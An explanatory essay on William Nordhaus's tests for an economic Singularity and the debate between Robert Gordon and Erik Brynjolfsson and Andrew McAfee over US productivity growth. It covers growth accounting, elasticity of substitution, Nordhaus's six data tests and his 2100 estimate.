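# William Nordhaus's Test for an Economic Singularity and the Gordon–Brynjolfsson Debate on Productivity

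## The productivity slowdown and two forecasts of what would follow

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his work on climate change, tested in 2015 whether US data showed signs of runaway growth from computing. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University studies the long history of American productivity, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), study how businesses use information technology. Gordon disagrees with them about whether digital technology will bring back the fast growth in living standards that Americans had for most of the twentieth century, or growth will stay slow.

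### Two measures of productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves a day with 100 hours of work produces 10 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a better oven and the same staff bake 1,060 loaves in the same hours, labor productivity rises 6 percent.

Some of that gain comes simply from having more equipment per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, capital as well as labor. Its growth is what remains after subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by the share of income that the input earns:

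TFP growth = output growth − (labor share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose the bakery's capital grew 9 percent and capital earns a third of income. Extra capital then accounts for 3 of the 6 percentage points of growth and extra hours for none, so TFP grew 3 percent. Economists often treat TFP as a rough measure of innovation, though it also includes everything statisticians failed to measure.

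Gordon mostly argues from labor productivity. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he reasons that firms buy new capital largely because somebody has invented something worth buying, so subtracting capital's contribution to growth also subtracts part of innovation's. On this view, only innovation and a better-educated workforce raise output per hour in the long run.

### The slowdown, the revival and the relapse

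Gordon splits the record since 1891 into four periods. The figures are for the whole US economy.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Years to double at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1891–1972 | 2.36 | 29 |
| 1972–1996 | 1.38 | 50 |
| 1996–2004 | 2.54 | 27 |
| 2004–2013 | 1.33 | 52 |

Americans felt the first slowdown less than the table suggests. Women were moving into paid work, which raised hours per person by 0.57 percent a year between 1972 and 1996, and output per person still grew 1.95 percent a year. After 1996 hours per person began to fall. So when productivity growth dropped again after 2004, rising hours no longer offset it, and output per person grew just 0.76 percent a year through 2013.

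The slowdown was hard to explain for anyone who expected computers to raise productivity substantially. In 1987 Robert Solow, the MIT economist who founded modern growth theory, remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. One explanation, from the economist Daniel Sichel, was that computers still made up too small a part of the capital stock to noticeably affect national productivity. This seemed plausible when growth picked up in the mid-1990s as the internet spread, but less so ten years later, when computers were in use throughout the economy and productivity growth had fallen back to its rate at the time of Solow's remark.

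Gordon rejects the financial crisis as an explanation for the slow productivity growth in the last row of the table. His econometric work found that productivity growth has had no regular relationship to the business cycle since the mid-1980s, so a deep recession and a weak recovery shouldn't by themselves have lowered it.

### Gordon: the great inventions could happen only once

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first (1750 to 1830) brought steam and railroads. The second (1870 to 1900) brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, chemicals, the telephone and motion pictures. The third, which began around 1960, brought computers, the web and mobile phones. In his account, the second was by far the most important, and its effects took a century to work through the economy because air conditioning,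 jet travel and the interstate highways all followed from the original inventions. That process was mostly complete by about 1970.

The argument rests on these changes having limits. Once a household is connected to the electricity grid, for example, it can't gain that benefit again. In the mid-1880s, a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying about 35 tons of water. Piped water eliminated that work, so the same gain can't be repeated. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners now fly a little slower to save fuel. The country has already gone from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban.

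Digital technology, by comparison, changed fewer parts of life. It transformed offices, shops, communication and entertainment, but apart from the microwave oven, a kitchen in 2013 differed little from one in the 1950s. Much of the labor saving also came early. Phone companies used computers to print bills in the 1960s, airlines used computer reservation systems in the 1970s, and bar-code scanners and cash machines spread in the 1980s. After 2000, Gordon argues, inventors turned to smaller and better devices for entertainment and communication, which people enjoyed but which replaced little human work.

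Gordon also calculated that if productivity had stayed on its 1972–96 trend, an hour of American work would have produced $49.60 of output in 2012 (in 2005 dollars). It actually produced $53.90, and the $4.30 gap is one estimate of what the internet boom added. On the 1948–72 trend, an hour would have produced $83.20. By this estimate, the boom made up about 13 percent of the output per hour lost when the gains from older inventions ran out.

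The 2014 paper added evidence that the boom was a one-off. The price of computing and communications equipment, adjusted for performance, was falling 15 percent a year in 1998 and barely 1 percent a year in 2012. Manufacturing capacity growth jumped from 2–3 percent a year to 7 percent in the late 1990s, then turned negative in 2011–12. Makers of computing and communications equipment produced 3 percent of US manufacturing value added in 1972, 8.5 percent at the peak in late 2000, and 3 percent again in 2013. That last series partly reflects production moving to Asia, so it measures the location of factories more than the pace of technological improvement. The price series is the strongest evidence of the three, since cheaper computing is the usual explanation for the boom.

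The ceiling argument still has a gap. The gains from any one invention, such as plumbing, are limited, but that is no evidence of a limit on the number of new inventions. Gordon more or less concedes this. The 2012 paper warns against predicting an end to innovation, and the 2014 paper drops any claim that innovation will falter and assumes that the next forty years will match the last forty. This version of the forecast is hard to dismiss as a failure of imagination, because the slowdown it relies on had already happened.

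### The headwinds and the forecasts

Gordon's second argument is that growth would slow even if inventors kept up their pace, because of what he calls "headwinds". Baby boomers are retiring, which lowers hours worked per person. Educational attainment has stopped rising. Because of inequality, much of the growth goes to the top 1 percent. Governments will have to raise taxes or cut benefits to deal with their debts (in 2012 he also counted household debt). His 2012 list also included competition from cheaper foreign labor and the costs of energy and environmental policy.

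Both papers turn these into subtractions from a past growth rate, in percentage points a year.

| Step | 2012 paper | 2014 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting growth of output per person | 1.8 (the 1987–2007 rate) | 2.0 (the 1891–2007 rate) |
| Demography | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Education | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Globalization | −0.2 | no figure |
| Energy and environment | −0.2 | no figure |
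| Debt | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Slower innovation since 1972 | none | −0.6 |
| What remains | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 0.2 percent figure got most of the attention, though it deserves the least. It refers to growth in the consumption (2012) or disposable income (2014) of the bottom 99 percent, not growth in the whole economy. Gordon's column starts with output per person for the whole country, but the deductions for inequality and taxes change who gets the money and need not shrink the total. Gordon also chose the endpoint in 2012 for "shock value", because 0.2 percent was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700. The 2014 paper arrives at the same number from a different start with different deductions. Both facts should make a reader doubt the figure's precision.

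In 2012 Gordon argued that the headwinds were reducing long-run growth in output per person to half or less of the 1.9 percent a year that the country averaged from 1860 to 2007. In 2014 he forecast labor productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year over the following 25 to 40 years. He started from the 1.59 percent average since 1972 and subtracted 0.27 points for stagnant education, an estimate by the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson. He expected falling hours per person to reduce growth in output per person further, to 0.9 percent a year. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, retold the history at full length and lowered the productivity forecast slightly, to 1.2 percent a year for 2015 to 2040. Later data can test these productivity forecasts.

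### Running water or the iPad

In his best-known thought experiment, Gordon asked audiences to choose between two options. Option A is to keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but give up everything invented since. Option B is to have everything invented in the following decade, including Facebook and the iPad, but haul water into the house and walk to an outhouse at three in the morning in the rain. Audiences laughed because nearly everyone wanted Option A.

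This shows that people value one nineteenth-century invention more than ten years of consumer gadgets, which is a fair response to the idea that the smartphone changed daily life more than anything before it. But it is weak evidence about growth, because it compares the whole value of a finished technology with one decade's additions to an unfinished one, and growth consists of additions. The same test would rank farming above electricity, since nobody would give up food for electric light, yet electricity helped drive eighty years of fast growth. The result also depends on the cutoff date. In 2013, Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conference, asked an audience to choose between indoor plumbing and the whole internet, and plumbing won by only 60 to 40, according to a report on the news site MacSurfer.

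### Brynjolfsson and McAfee: the second machine age

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee take the other side. They argue that computers are beginning to multiply people's capacity for mental work, as steam power and its successors multiplied muscle power, and that most of the effect is still to come. Brynjolfsson (2013) had already given the reasons in a TED talk, *The key to growth?*, describing the new technology as "digital, exponential and combinatorial".

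The exponential part is about the power of computers, which for decades doubled every year or two. The book explains it with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the pile is about four billion grains, which is large but imaginable, but on the second half of the board the quantities become absurd. Counting from 1958 with a doubling every 18 months, Brynjolfsson and McAfee calculate that computing reached the second half in 2006. People keep misjudging exponential growth because they expect steady change. Brynjolfsson, for example, used to teach students that a computer couldn't drive a car through traffic, and later rode down Route 101 in a car driven by a computer.

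Once someone has made a digital good, such as a song, a map or a program, each additional copy is perfect, costs almost nothing and arrives almost at once. This makes digital goods abundant but hard to measure in economic statistics, because a free product adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP). Brynjolfsson estimated that the US figures missed more than $300 billion a year of free goods and services on the internet.

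The combinatorial argument is Brynjolfsson and McAfee's direct answer to Gordon. They treat ideas as building blocks, so that each invention adds to the supply of possible inventions, whereas pessimists tend to assume that the easiest ideas have already been used up. One of Brynjolfsson's undergraduates wrote an app in a few weeks that eventually reached 1.3 million users. This was possible because Facebook already existed, built on the web, which was itself built on the internet. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, though most pairs are worthless. Following the economist Martin Weitzman, Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that the bottleneck then becomes finding the good ones.

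Their main example of machines taking on mental work was Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2013 companies were trying it in call centers, law, banking and medicine. Brynjolfsson thought machine learning might be the most important invention of all.

So why had none of this shown up in the numbers? Brynjolfsson's answer was history. American factories began to electrify in the 1890s, and their productivity hardly moved for thirty years. The first managers took out the steam engine, put in an electric motor and left the building as it was. A later generation redesigned the factory around electricity, and output per hour often doubled or tripled. Electricity was a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries and needs further inventions and reorganization to pay off, and Brynjolfsson puts the computer in the same class. (He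 later turned this delay into a formal claim about measurement, the productivity J-curve.)

Brynjolfsson's camp was optimistic about output but much more pessimistic about jobs. He told the TED audience that productivity had decoupled from employment and that the typical worker's income was stagnating. Gordon's camp described inequality in much the same way.

### The exchange of 2013 and 2014

Gordon and Brynjolfsson gave their TED talks back to back in February 2013 and then debated on stage. They disagreed about the recent past as well as the future. Gordon, in *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, called the productivity gains of the dot-com years temporary. Brynjolfsson said that productivity had grown faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Much of this disagreement comes from how they divided the years. The 1990s include five or six slow years before the boom, and the 2000s include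 the boom's last four. Spreading Gordon's period averages over the two calendar decades gives growth of about 1.8 percent a year in each. Gordon's dates are more informative on this point because comparing decades hides the renewed slowdown after 2004.

According to MacSurfer's account of the discussion, Gordon asked whether any machine could match the range of things a person does, since a robot couldn't board a plane to Long Beach and give a talk. Brynjolfsson replied that machines are most useful when they solve problems differently from people. Gordon, who had the last word, said robots would enrich their owners and put workers out of a job. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, since output per hour would shoot up if robots replaced workers on a large scale, and Gordon was forecasting that it wouldn't.

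Anderson also asked whether progress would slow or accelerate, and few people raised their hands for slowing. McAfee beat Gordon by a similar margin that June, 71 percent to 29, in an online debate at *The Economist* on the proposition that technological change is accelerating. The votes are a fair indication of opinion in 2013, but they don't help determine whether progress would slow or accelerate.

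Gordon replied to the book in print within weeks of its publication. He objects that Brynjolfsson and McAfee go from the steam engine to the computer, skipping the electricity, engines and plumbing in between, and so count the computer age as the *second* machine age. The book illustrates how fast things now change by describing one author emailing the other a file where he would once have handed over a disk, but Gordon points out that people were already emailing files in 1993. He also complains that the optimists never give a growth rate or a year. Taken literally, acceleration means that productivity should have grown faster in 2003–13 than in 1993–2003, but it grew more slowly.

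Gordon then went through the promised inventions one at a time. Baxter, a $25,000 factory robot, had to be carried to its demonstration in a suitcase. Companies used big data mostly to take customers from each other. A driverless car would let commuters do their email, a small gain compared with the car itself, and a driverless truck would still need someone to carry the packages to the door. These were judgments about the machines of 2013, and software has since gone far beyond the narrow systems he described. But he based his 1.3 percent forecast on the average since 1972, less the allowance for education, and not on these judgments. He also pointed out that output per hour grew only 0.75 percent a year between 2010 and 2013, when smartphones and tablets were spreading across the country.

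On free goods, Gordon answered that GDP has always missed what people gain beyond the price they pay, including the benefit of getting horse manure off city streets. An economist who heard both men on a panel wrote in Equitable Growth's *Cato Institute Conference* that economists usually measure how fast the cost of a given bundle of goods falls, while Brynjolfsson wanted to know how fast the cost of a given level of well-being falls. That is a reasonable question, but the gains Brynjolfsson estimated explain little of the productivity slowdown. US GDP was about $16 trillion at the time, so even if all of his $300 billion had appeared within ten years, it would have added less than 0.2 points to annual growth, which had fallen by 1.2 points after 2004.

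Gordon's data could not refute the optimists' argument that productivity gains lag behind investment in computers. He even used the argument himself, citing research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues to explain why productivity kept growing fast until 2004, well after that investment had slumped. The figures up to 2013 were consistent both with Gordon's view that the 1996–2004 boom was the delayed benefit of computers and had ended, and with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's view that more of the benefit was still to come.

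Neither side was forecasting a Singularity. Gordon was arguing about whether growth would be 1 percent or 2. Brynjolfsson and McAfee described the growth of computing power as exponential but gave no figure for economic growth, and they mention the Singularity near the end of their book without predicting it. Even so, the panel was titled "Stagnation, Singularity, or Something in Between?" Nordhaus's threshold for an economic Singularity was growth of 20 percent a year, about eight times the rate of productivity growth during the dot-com boom.

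## Nordhaus's model and his tests of the data

Between 1940 and 2014, the cost of a standard computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by about 53 percent a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asks what it would take for progress that fast in one industry to speed up growth in the whole economy. He answers that this depends on whether information can replace other goods and inputs. Information can't replace food, and making almost anything takes labor, energy and materials as well as computing. If firms need those other inputs in more or less fixed proportions, growth would hardly change even if computing became nearly free.

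### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. If computing gets 1 percent cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using 1.25 percent more computing per hour of labor, the elasticity is 1.25.

Suppose a firm spends half its budget on computing and half on clerks, and the relative price of computing halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm uses about 1.4 times as much computing per clerk. That isn't enough to make up for the lower price, so computing falls to 41 percent of the budget. With an elasticity of 1, the firm uses twice as much and the budget stays evenly split. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much and computing rises to 67 percent of the budget.

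An input's contribution to growth depends on its share of spending. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the improving input's share keeps rising. If it is below 1, the share keeps falling, and further improvement eventually makes almost no difference to growth.

### Why growth accelerates when the elasticity is above 1

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, whose quality improves at a constant rate *h*. The other is labor, which grows slowly or not at all and stands in for everything else. People save a fixed fraction of output, and their savings become new capital. Output growth is then a weighted average:

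output growth = α × (*h* + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Here α is the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more capital, which equals capital's share of income under perfect competition. The elasticity determines how α changes.

- **Below 1:** α falls toward zero. Output ends up growing no faster than the workforce, so output per person stops growing.
- **Equal to 1:** α stays constant, and output per worker settles at a growth rate of α*h*/(1 − α). If capital earns a third of income and improves 10 percent a year, that is 5 percent a year, which is fast but steady.
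- **Above 1:** α rises toward one, and growth accelerates.

Normally, investment can't sustain growth by itself. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why with the example of a factory that keeps adding machines but no workers. Eventually every worker is fully occupied, and another machine adds very little. As α approaches one, labor stops being a bottleneck and output becomes proportional to the quantity of capital times its quality, so doubling the machines doubles output.

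Suppose a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and people save 20 percent of output. Saving then adds 10 percent a year to the capital stock, before depreciation. If the quality of capital improves 10 percent a year, after seven years a dollar of capital produces about a dollar of output, and the same saving rate adds 20 percent a year. Seven years later it adds 40 percent. The growth rate itself grows exponentially. This requires that capital can replace labor and that it keeps improving. Without continued improvement, growth would be fast but would not keep accelerating.

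The result surprised Nordhaus enough that he ran a simulation, setting the elasticity at 1.25, holding labor constant and letting capital improve 10 percent a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, yet by year 80 wages are growing 200 percent a year, because labor receives a tiny share of an enormous output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that wages in this kind of model stagnate only if capital and labor are perfect substitutes. Otherwise, abundant capital makes each worker a little more productive.

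The simulation's two most important assumptions are an elasticity above 1 and steady improvement in capital. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) needs neither. Each task that people or machines perform produces data that make machines better at that task, with diminishing returns. As data and capital accumulate, machines take over more tasks. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, even though capital and labor can be poor substitutes at any given moment. (In Nordhaus's model, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date.) So an elasticity below 1 in today's data would not rule out a Singularity if automation keeps changing which tasks machines can do.

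Scarce resources could prevent unlimited acceleration, though not necessarily a large increase in growth. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, such as land, that always earns 5 percent of income. Automation then raises growth to a constant rate more than ten times higher than before. Nordhaus is less worried about resources. He calculates that the energy needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

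### Why consumer demand alone isn't enough

Consumers can also shift their spending toward information. Nordhaus uses an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts, where productivity grows quickly in the first and hardly at all in the second. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, handicrafts come to dominate spending and growth slows, which the economist William Baumol called the cost disease. If the elasticity is above 1, information comes to dominate spending and growth speeds up, which Nordhaus calls "Baumol's growth euphoria". But total growth is an average of the two sectors' rates, so it cannot exceed the rate in information. Runaway growth requires information capital that helps produce more information capital.

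Even the bounded gain builds slowly. In 2000, computers made up about 2 percent of the relevant spending. With an elasticity of 1.25 and relative prices falling 10 percent a year, their share would reach 2.6 percent after a decade and raise annual growth by 0.06 percentage points.

Nordhaus compared prices and spending across as many as 90 categories of US consumption. Between 1929 and 2012, categories that became relatively more expensive tended to take a larger share of spending. The relationship reversed after 1990, but too weakly to be statistically significant. He estimates that, overall, these shifts lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

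### The six tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs of the supply-side mechanism in US data. These are the results in his revised draft, Nordhaus (2017).

| What should happen before a Singularity | US data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
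| Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and 0.47 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Information equipment and intellectual property went from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Hidden productivity appearing outside the IT industries | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

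The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor matters most, but Nordhaus admits that on this question "the data speak softly if at all". Published estimates he reviews include 0.7 for US manufacturing and about 1.25 for a sample of many countries. His own estimate for the US since 1948 is 1.08 if he assumes that technology favored neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias. Capital's share may have risen because firms substituted capital for labor or because new technology favored capital, and the data can't easily separate these explanations.

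Other economists also haven't settled whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. Chilarescu (2021), in *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one*, cites three studies with estimates below 1, one with an estimate above 1, and evidence that the elasticity is higher in richer countries. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it is currently no higher than 1. They define transformative AI as AI that would make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own, so estimates from past data can't rule out such AI.

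Nordhaus also calculated elasticities for information capital alone, using changes in its price and its share of the capital stock. The elasticity for information-processing equipment was 1.57 from 1929 to 2015, but 0.71 from 2000 to 2015. In the later period it was 0.60 for computers and 1.25 for software. After 2000, the quantity of computers didn't grow enough to offset their falling prices, so their share of the capital stock fell. This weakens the accelerationists' case, since computers were the original reason for expecting a Singularity.

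The capital-output test is weaker evidence than its result suggests. In Nordhaus's model, output eventually becomes proportional to quality-adjusted capital, so the capital-output ratio stops rising. Without the quality adjustment, the ratio falls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, explains in *Tracking the economic singularity* that it leaves this indicator out of its tracker partly for that reason.

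The productivity test is much more convincing. Singularity here means faster growth, which hadn't appeared. But this test can't give much warning, because productivity would accelerate only once the process was well under way. The two positive tests could show an approaching Singularity early.

The list of tests changed between versions. The 2015 draft had seven, two of them positive, as in the 2017 version. A link post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, describes two tests that the 2017 table leaves out: whether capital prices were falling quickly and whether wages were accelerating. Neither was happening. Real wages grew 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s and 1.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2013.

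The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), again had six tests. In its introduction, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the finding that the Singularity is not near a "tentative conclusion" and presents the tests as a source of early warning. Some of the evidence was old by then. The capital stock spreadsheet in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) was last modified in June 2014, though the productivity files date from 2019.

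### The year 2100

Nordhaus used the two positive tests to estimate dates for a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. That share was roughly 40 percent in 2015. If it rises 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80 percent after 85 years, in 2100. He allows 20 years either way, depending on the sample period.

That margin is too narrow, because the 0.47 figure describes only the years since 2000. At the rate of about 0.2 points a year that Nordhaus finds since 1990, the same rise would take two centuries. Information capital's share of the capital stock also gives a later date. If it keeps compounding at its 1960–2012 rate, it will reach 80 percent in around 140 years.

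A straight line is also not what the model predicts. In the model, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share changes at this rate:

growth of the share ratio = (σ − 1)/σ × growth of effective capital per worker

where σ is the elasticity and effective capital is quantity times quality. Going from 40 to 80 percent means raising the ratio from 2:3 to 4:1, a sixfold increase. The table gives the number of years this takes.

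| Elasticity (σ) | Effective capital per worker grows 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 394 | 197 | 99 |
| 1.25 | 179 | 90 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 108 | 54 | 27 |
| 2 | 72 | 36 | 18 |

Nordhaus's 85 years is close to the entry for an elasticity of 1.25 and growth of 10 percent. Doubling capital's growth rate halves the wait, and raising the elasticity to 1.5 shortens it to 54 years. If the elasticity is 1 or less, growth in effective capital never raises capital's share. His estimates of the elasticity range from well below 1 to somewhat above it, so the data he used are consistent with dates from the middle of this century to never. His extrapolation also assumes that today's conditions will continue, while the Singularity hypothesis is that they will change.

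The 80 percent threshold also depends on the simulation's settings. If capital improved 20 percent a year instead of 10, growth would pass 20 percent before capital's share reached 80 percent.

There is also reason to doubt that the recent rise in capital's share came from this mechanism. In the model, output per worker grows at capital's share times the growth of effective capital per worker. US output per hour grew about 1.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, so with a capital share near 40 percent, effective capital per hour should have grown about 4.5 percent a year. For that growth to raise the share by 0.47 points a year, the elasticity would have to be around 1.8, far above Nordhaus's estimates. Much of the rise more likely had other causes. Nordhaus says economists don't understand it well, and he cites work attributing much of it to housing or measurement problems. If other causes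 do explain much of the rise, the trend is poor evidence for a Singularity in 2100 or at any other date.

### Could the statistics be missing it?

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected that productivity was already exploding and the statistics failed to show it. Phones are an example. Nordhaus reports that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and took pictures about as good as those from a separate $100 to $200 camera. US statisticians made no explicit adjustment for improvements in cell phone quality.

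Nordhaus accepts that the official figures miss some gains, but he argues that most of these would appear elsewhere in the figures. Businesses bought 77 percent of the information technology sold in the US in 2002. If an airline's software improves more than statisticians realize, the airline flies more passengers with the same measured inputs, and its measured productivity rises. This argument works best for services and parts that firms use up. Computers that firms buy as investment count directly in GDP, so underestimating their quality lowers measured output as well as measured capital.

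He looked for these gains in industry data for 1987 to 2014. Computer and electronics manufacturing averaged TFP growth of 7.6 percent a year, but even there growth slowed from 11.0 percent before 2000 to 4.5 percent after. Air transportation came next, at 2.7 percent. Some industries sped up and others slowed, with no clear connection to how much information technology they used. The test is informative for industries such as steel and farming, where output is easy to count, and less informative for finance and health care, where statisticians may be missing output.

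That leaves the technology that consumers buy, about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate its productivity growth by 10 points a year, which he considers an upper bound, and concludes that they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 points. This is an arithmetic error, since 10 points on 2.5 percent of the economy is 0.25 points. He does a similar calculation correctly in the same appendix, where correcting an understatement of 2 points a year on telecommunications, which make up 2.3 percent of consumer spending, adds 0.05 points to consumption growth.

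Nordhaus wrote that the effect "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. The corrected figure is about a fifth of the 1.2-point fall in the growth of output per hour after 2004. To explain even that much, all of the understatement would have had to begin around 2004, because a constant error lowers measured growth equally before and after. The calculation also leaves out free services, because it includes only what consumers pay for. Mismeasurement could therefore matter more to the dispute between Gordon and Brynjolfsson than Nordhaus allowed, but it matters very little to his conclusion about the Singularity, because another quarter of a point would still leave growth far below 20 percent a year.

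## How each side read Nordhaus

In the 2015 draft of his study, Nordhaus wrote that he hoped the tests would provide a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily. He said the study was "not a tract for or against Singularity". He cited Gordon among the writers who expect stagnation, and he called Brynjolfsson and McAfee's view a "soft version" of the Singularity theory.

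### Was it a soft version of the Singularity?

The label fits what Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote about technology better than what they wrote about growth. Like Singularity theorists, they start from exponential progress in computing and expect machines to take over mental work. But Nordhaus's Singularity is growth that speeds up without limit, which they never forecast. Stephen Rose, reviewing Gordon's book for the journal *Democracy*, summarizes their projection as technological change that continues at a high rate.

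In a PBS report that also featured Gordon, Brynjolfsson hinted at the growth he had in mind. He said that people last talked this much about stagnation in the 1930s, and that the best decades ever for growth came next. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, puts growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970. Returning to that rate would roughly double the growth of the years after 2004, but that rate would be only a seventh of Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold.

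Nordhaus was more careful with Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI). Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but Nordhaus doesn't count him as an accelerationist because he expected productivity to keep rising without greatly accelerating. Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed less for computers than Simon did and gave no growth rate, so by the same standard they aren't accelerationists either. Nordhaus may have been thinking of what their premises imply. He argues that Simon's two beliefs conflict, because productivity probably would accelerate greatly if computers could do everything people do.

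In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus added Hal Varian to the people he grouped under the soft version. This made the label even broader, since Varian thought the gains had already arrived, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected most of them to come later.

### Nordhaus on Gordon

In 2016 Nordhaus reviewed Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* for The New York Review of Books. He and Gordon had been graduate students together at MIT in the 1960s. He called the book magnificent and checked its main claim against a TFP series he assembled from older historical estimates and official data on businesses. In that series, TFP growth fell from 1.7 percent a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0 percent in 1970–2014, about the same drop as in Gordon's figures. He concluded that Gordon's basic hypothesis "looks rock solid". He noted one difference in timing. Gordon emphasizes rapid productivity growth during the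 Great Depression and the Second World War, which Nordhaus's series doesn't show.

Nordhaus and Gordon differ more on the causes of the slowdown. Nordhaus calls it "a decline from one thousand cuts" and lists rising energy prices, more regulation and the shift from manufacturing to services, along with the shortage of great inventions that Gordon emphasizes. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed. In his Singularity paper, he found that changes in consumer spending lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, which suggests that the shift to services was a minor factor.

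The causes of the slowdown matter for the forecast. If there were many, some of the slowdown could reverse without another age of great inventions. Running water can be introduced only once, but energy prices can fall and governments can change regulations.

Nordhaus's view of measurement is close to Gordon's. He gives the example of lighting, where providing 800 lumens for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with incandescent bulbs and $35 with an LED bulb, but official statisticians assume a dollar buys the same amount of light before and after the switch. The statistics missed many such gains between 1870 and 1970, and GDP also leaves out better health and longer lives. Nordhaus accepts Gordon's argument that these omissions were larger in that century than later, so correcting them would make the slowdown look worse.

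The 2015 draft also roughly estimates the value of free internet services from the time people spend online. Nordhaus arrives at $135 billion a year, which would add 0.04 points to annual productivity growth since 1995, but his assumptions imply about three times as much. He supposes that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal use, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. That comes to about $400 billion a year, more than Brynjolfsson's estimate of $300 billion. It would still add only about 0.1 points a year to growth, so the error doesn't change his conclusion.

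Nordhaus was less willing to accept the forecast in Gordon's book that real income per person will grow 0.7 percent a year over the next quarter century, down from 1.3 percent in 2000–2015. He called such forecasts "highly speculative" and offered none of his own. He also wrote that the economic data show "no trace of a coming Singularity", which overstates his results, because two of his tests had come out positive. Still, with computers winning at chess and Go, he thought it "prudent to keep an eye on the evolution of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. In the 2015 draft, he went beyond growth rates to ask whether superintelligent machines would share our sense of justice, and what they would do if people irritated them.

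"Middle position" describes Nordhaus only loosely, because he made no growth forecast between Gordon's and the optimists'. He accepts most of Gordon's account of the past but doesn't extend it to the future.

### What Brynjolfsson and Gordon made of the study

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, mention Nordhaus's study in one sentence, reporting that the hypothesis of accelerating growth "fails a variety of tests". They list it with Gordon's work, the economist Tyler Cowen's reasons for expecting slow innovation, and evidence that researchers are becoming less productive. They call all this a "pessimistic view of future technological progress" and add that it had influenced official planning. Between 2016 and 2017, the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of labor productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent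 a year.

Nordhaus tested for growth that accelerates without limit. A negative result doesn't rule out a revival in productivity growth, so it is a misreading to call the study pessimistic. If labor productivity growth returned to the 2.8 percent a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for 1995–2004, the optimists would be right, but the Singularity would be no closer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not need to refute the tests either. They argue that weak productivity statistics and justified optimism about technology can coexist, because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology. They agree with Nordhaus and Gordon that mismeasurement explains little of the slowdown. McAfee did not co-write their paper, so it is not evidence of his opinion of Nordhaus's study.

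In his 2018 paper, Gordon asks whether robots and AI are about to improve explosively and destroy huge numbers of jobs, but he doesn't cite Nordhaus. He also didn't discuss Nordhaus's study in his remarks to PBS or in a 2016 debate at Northwestern. In his review, Nordhaus says only that Gordon has "no sympathy" for the idea of a Singularity.

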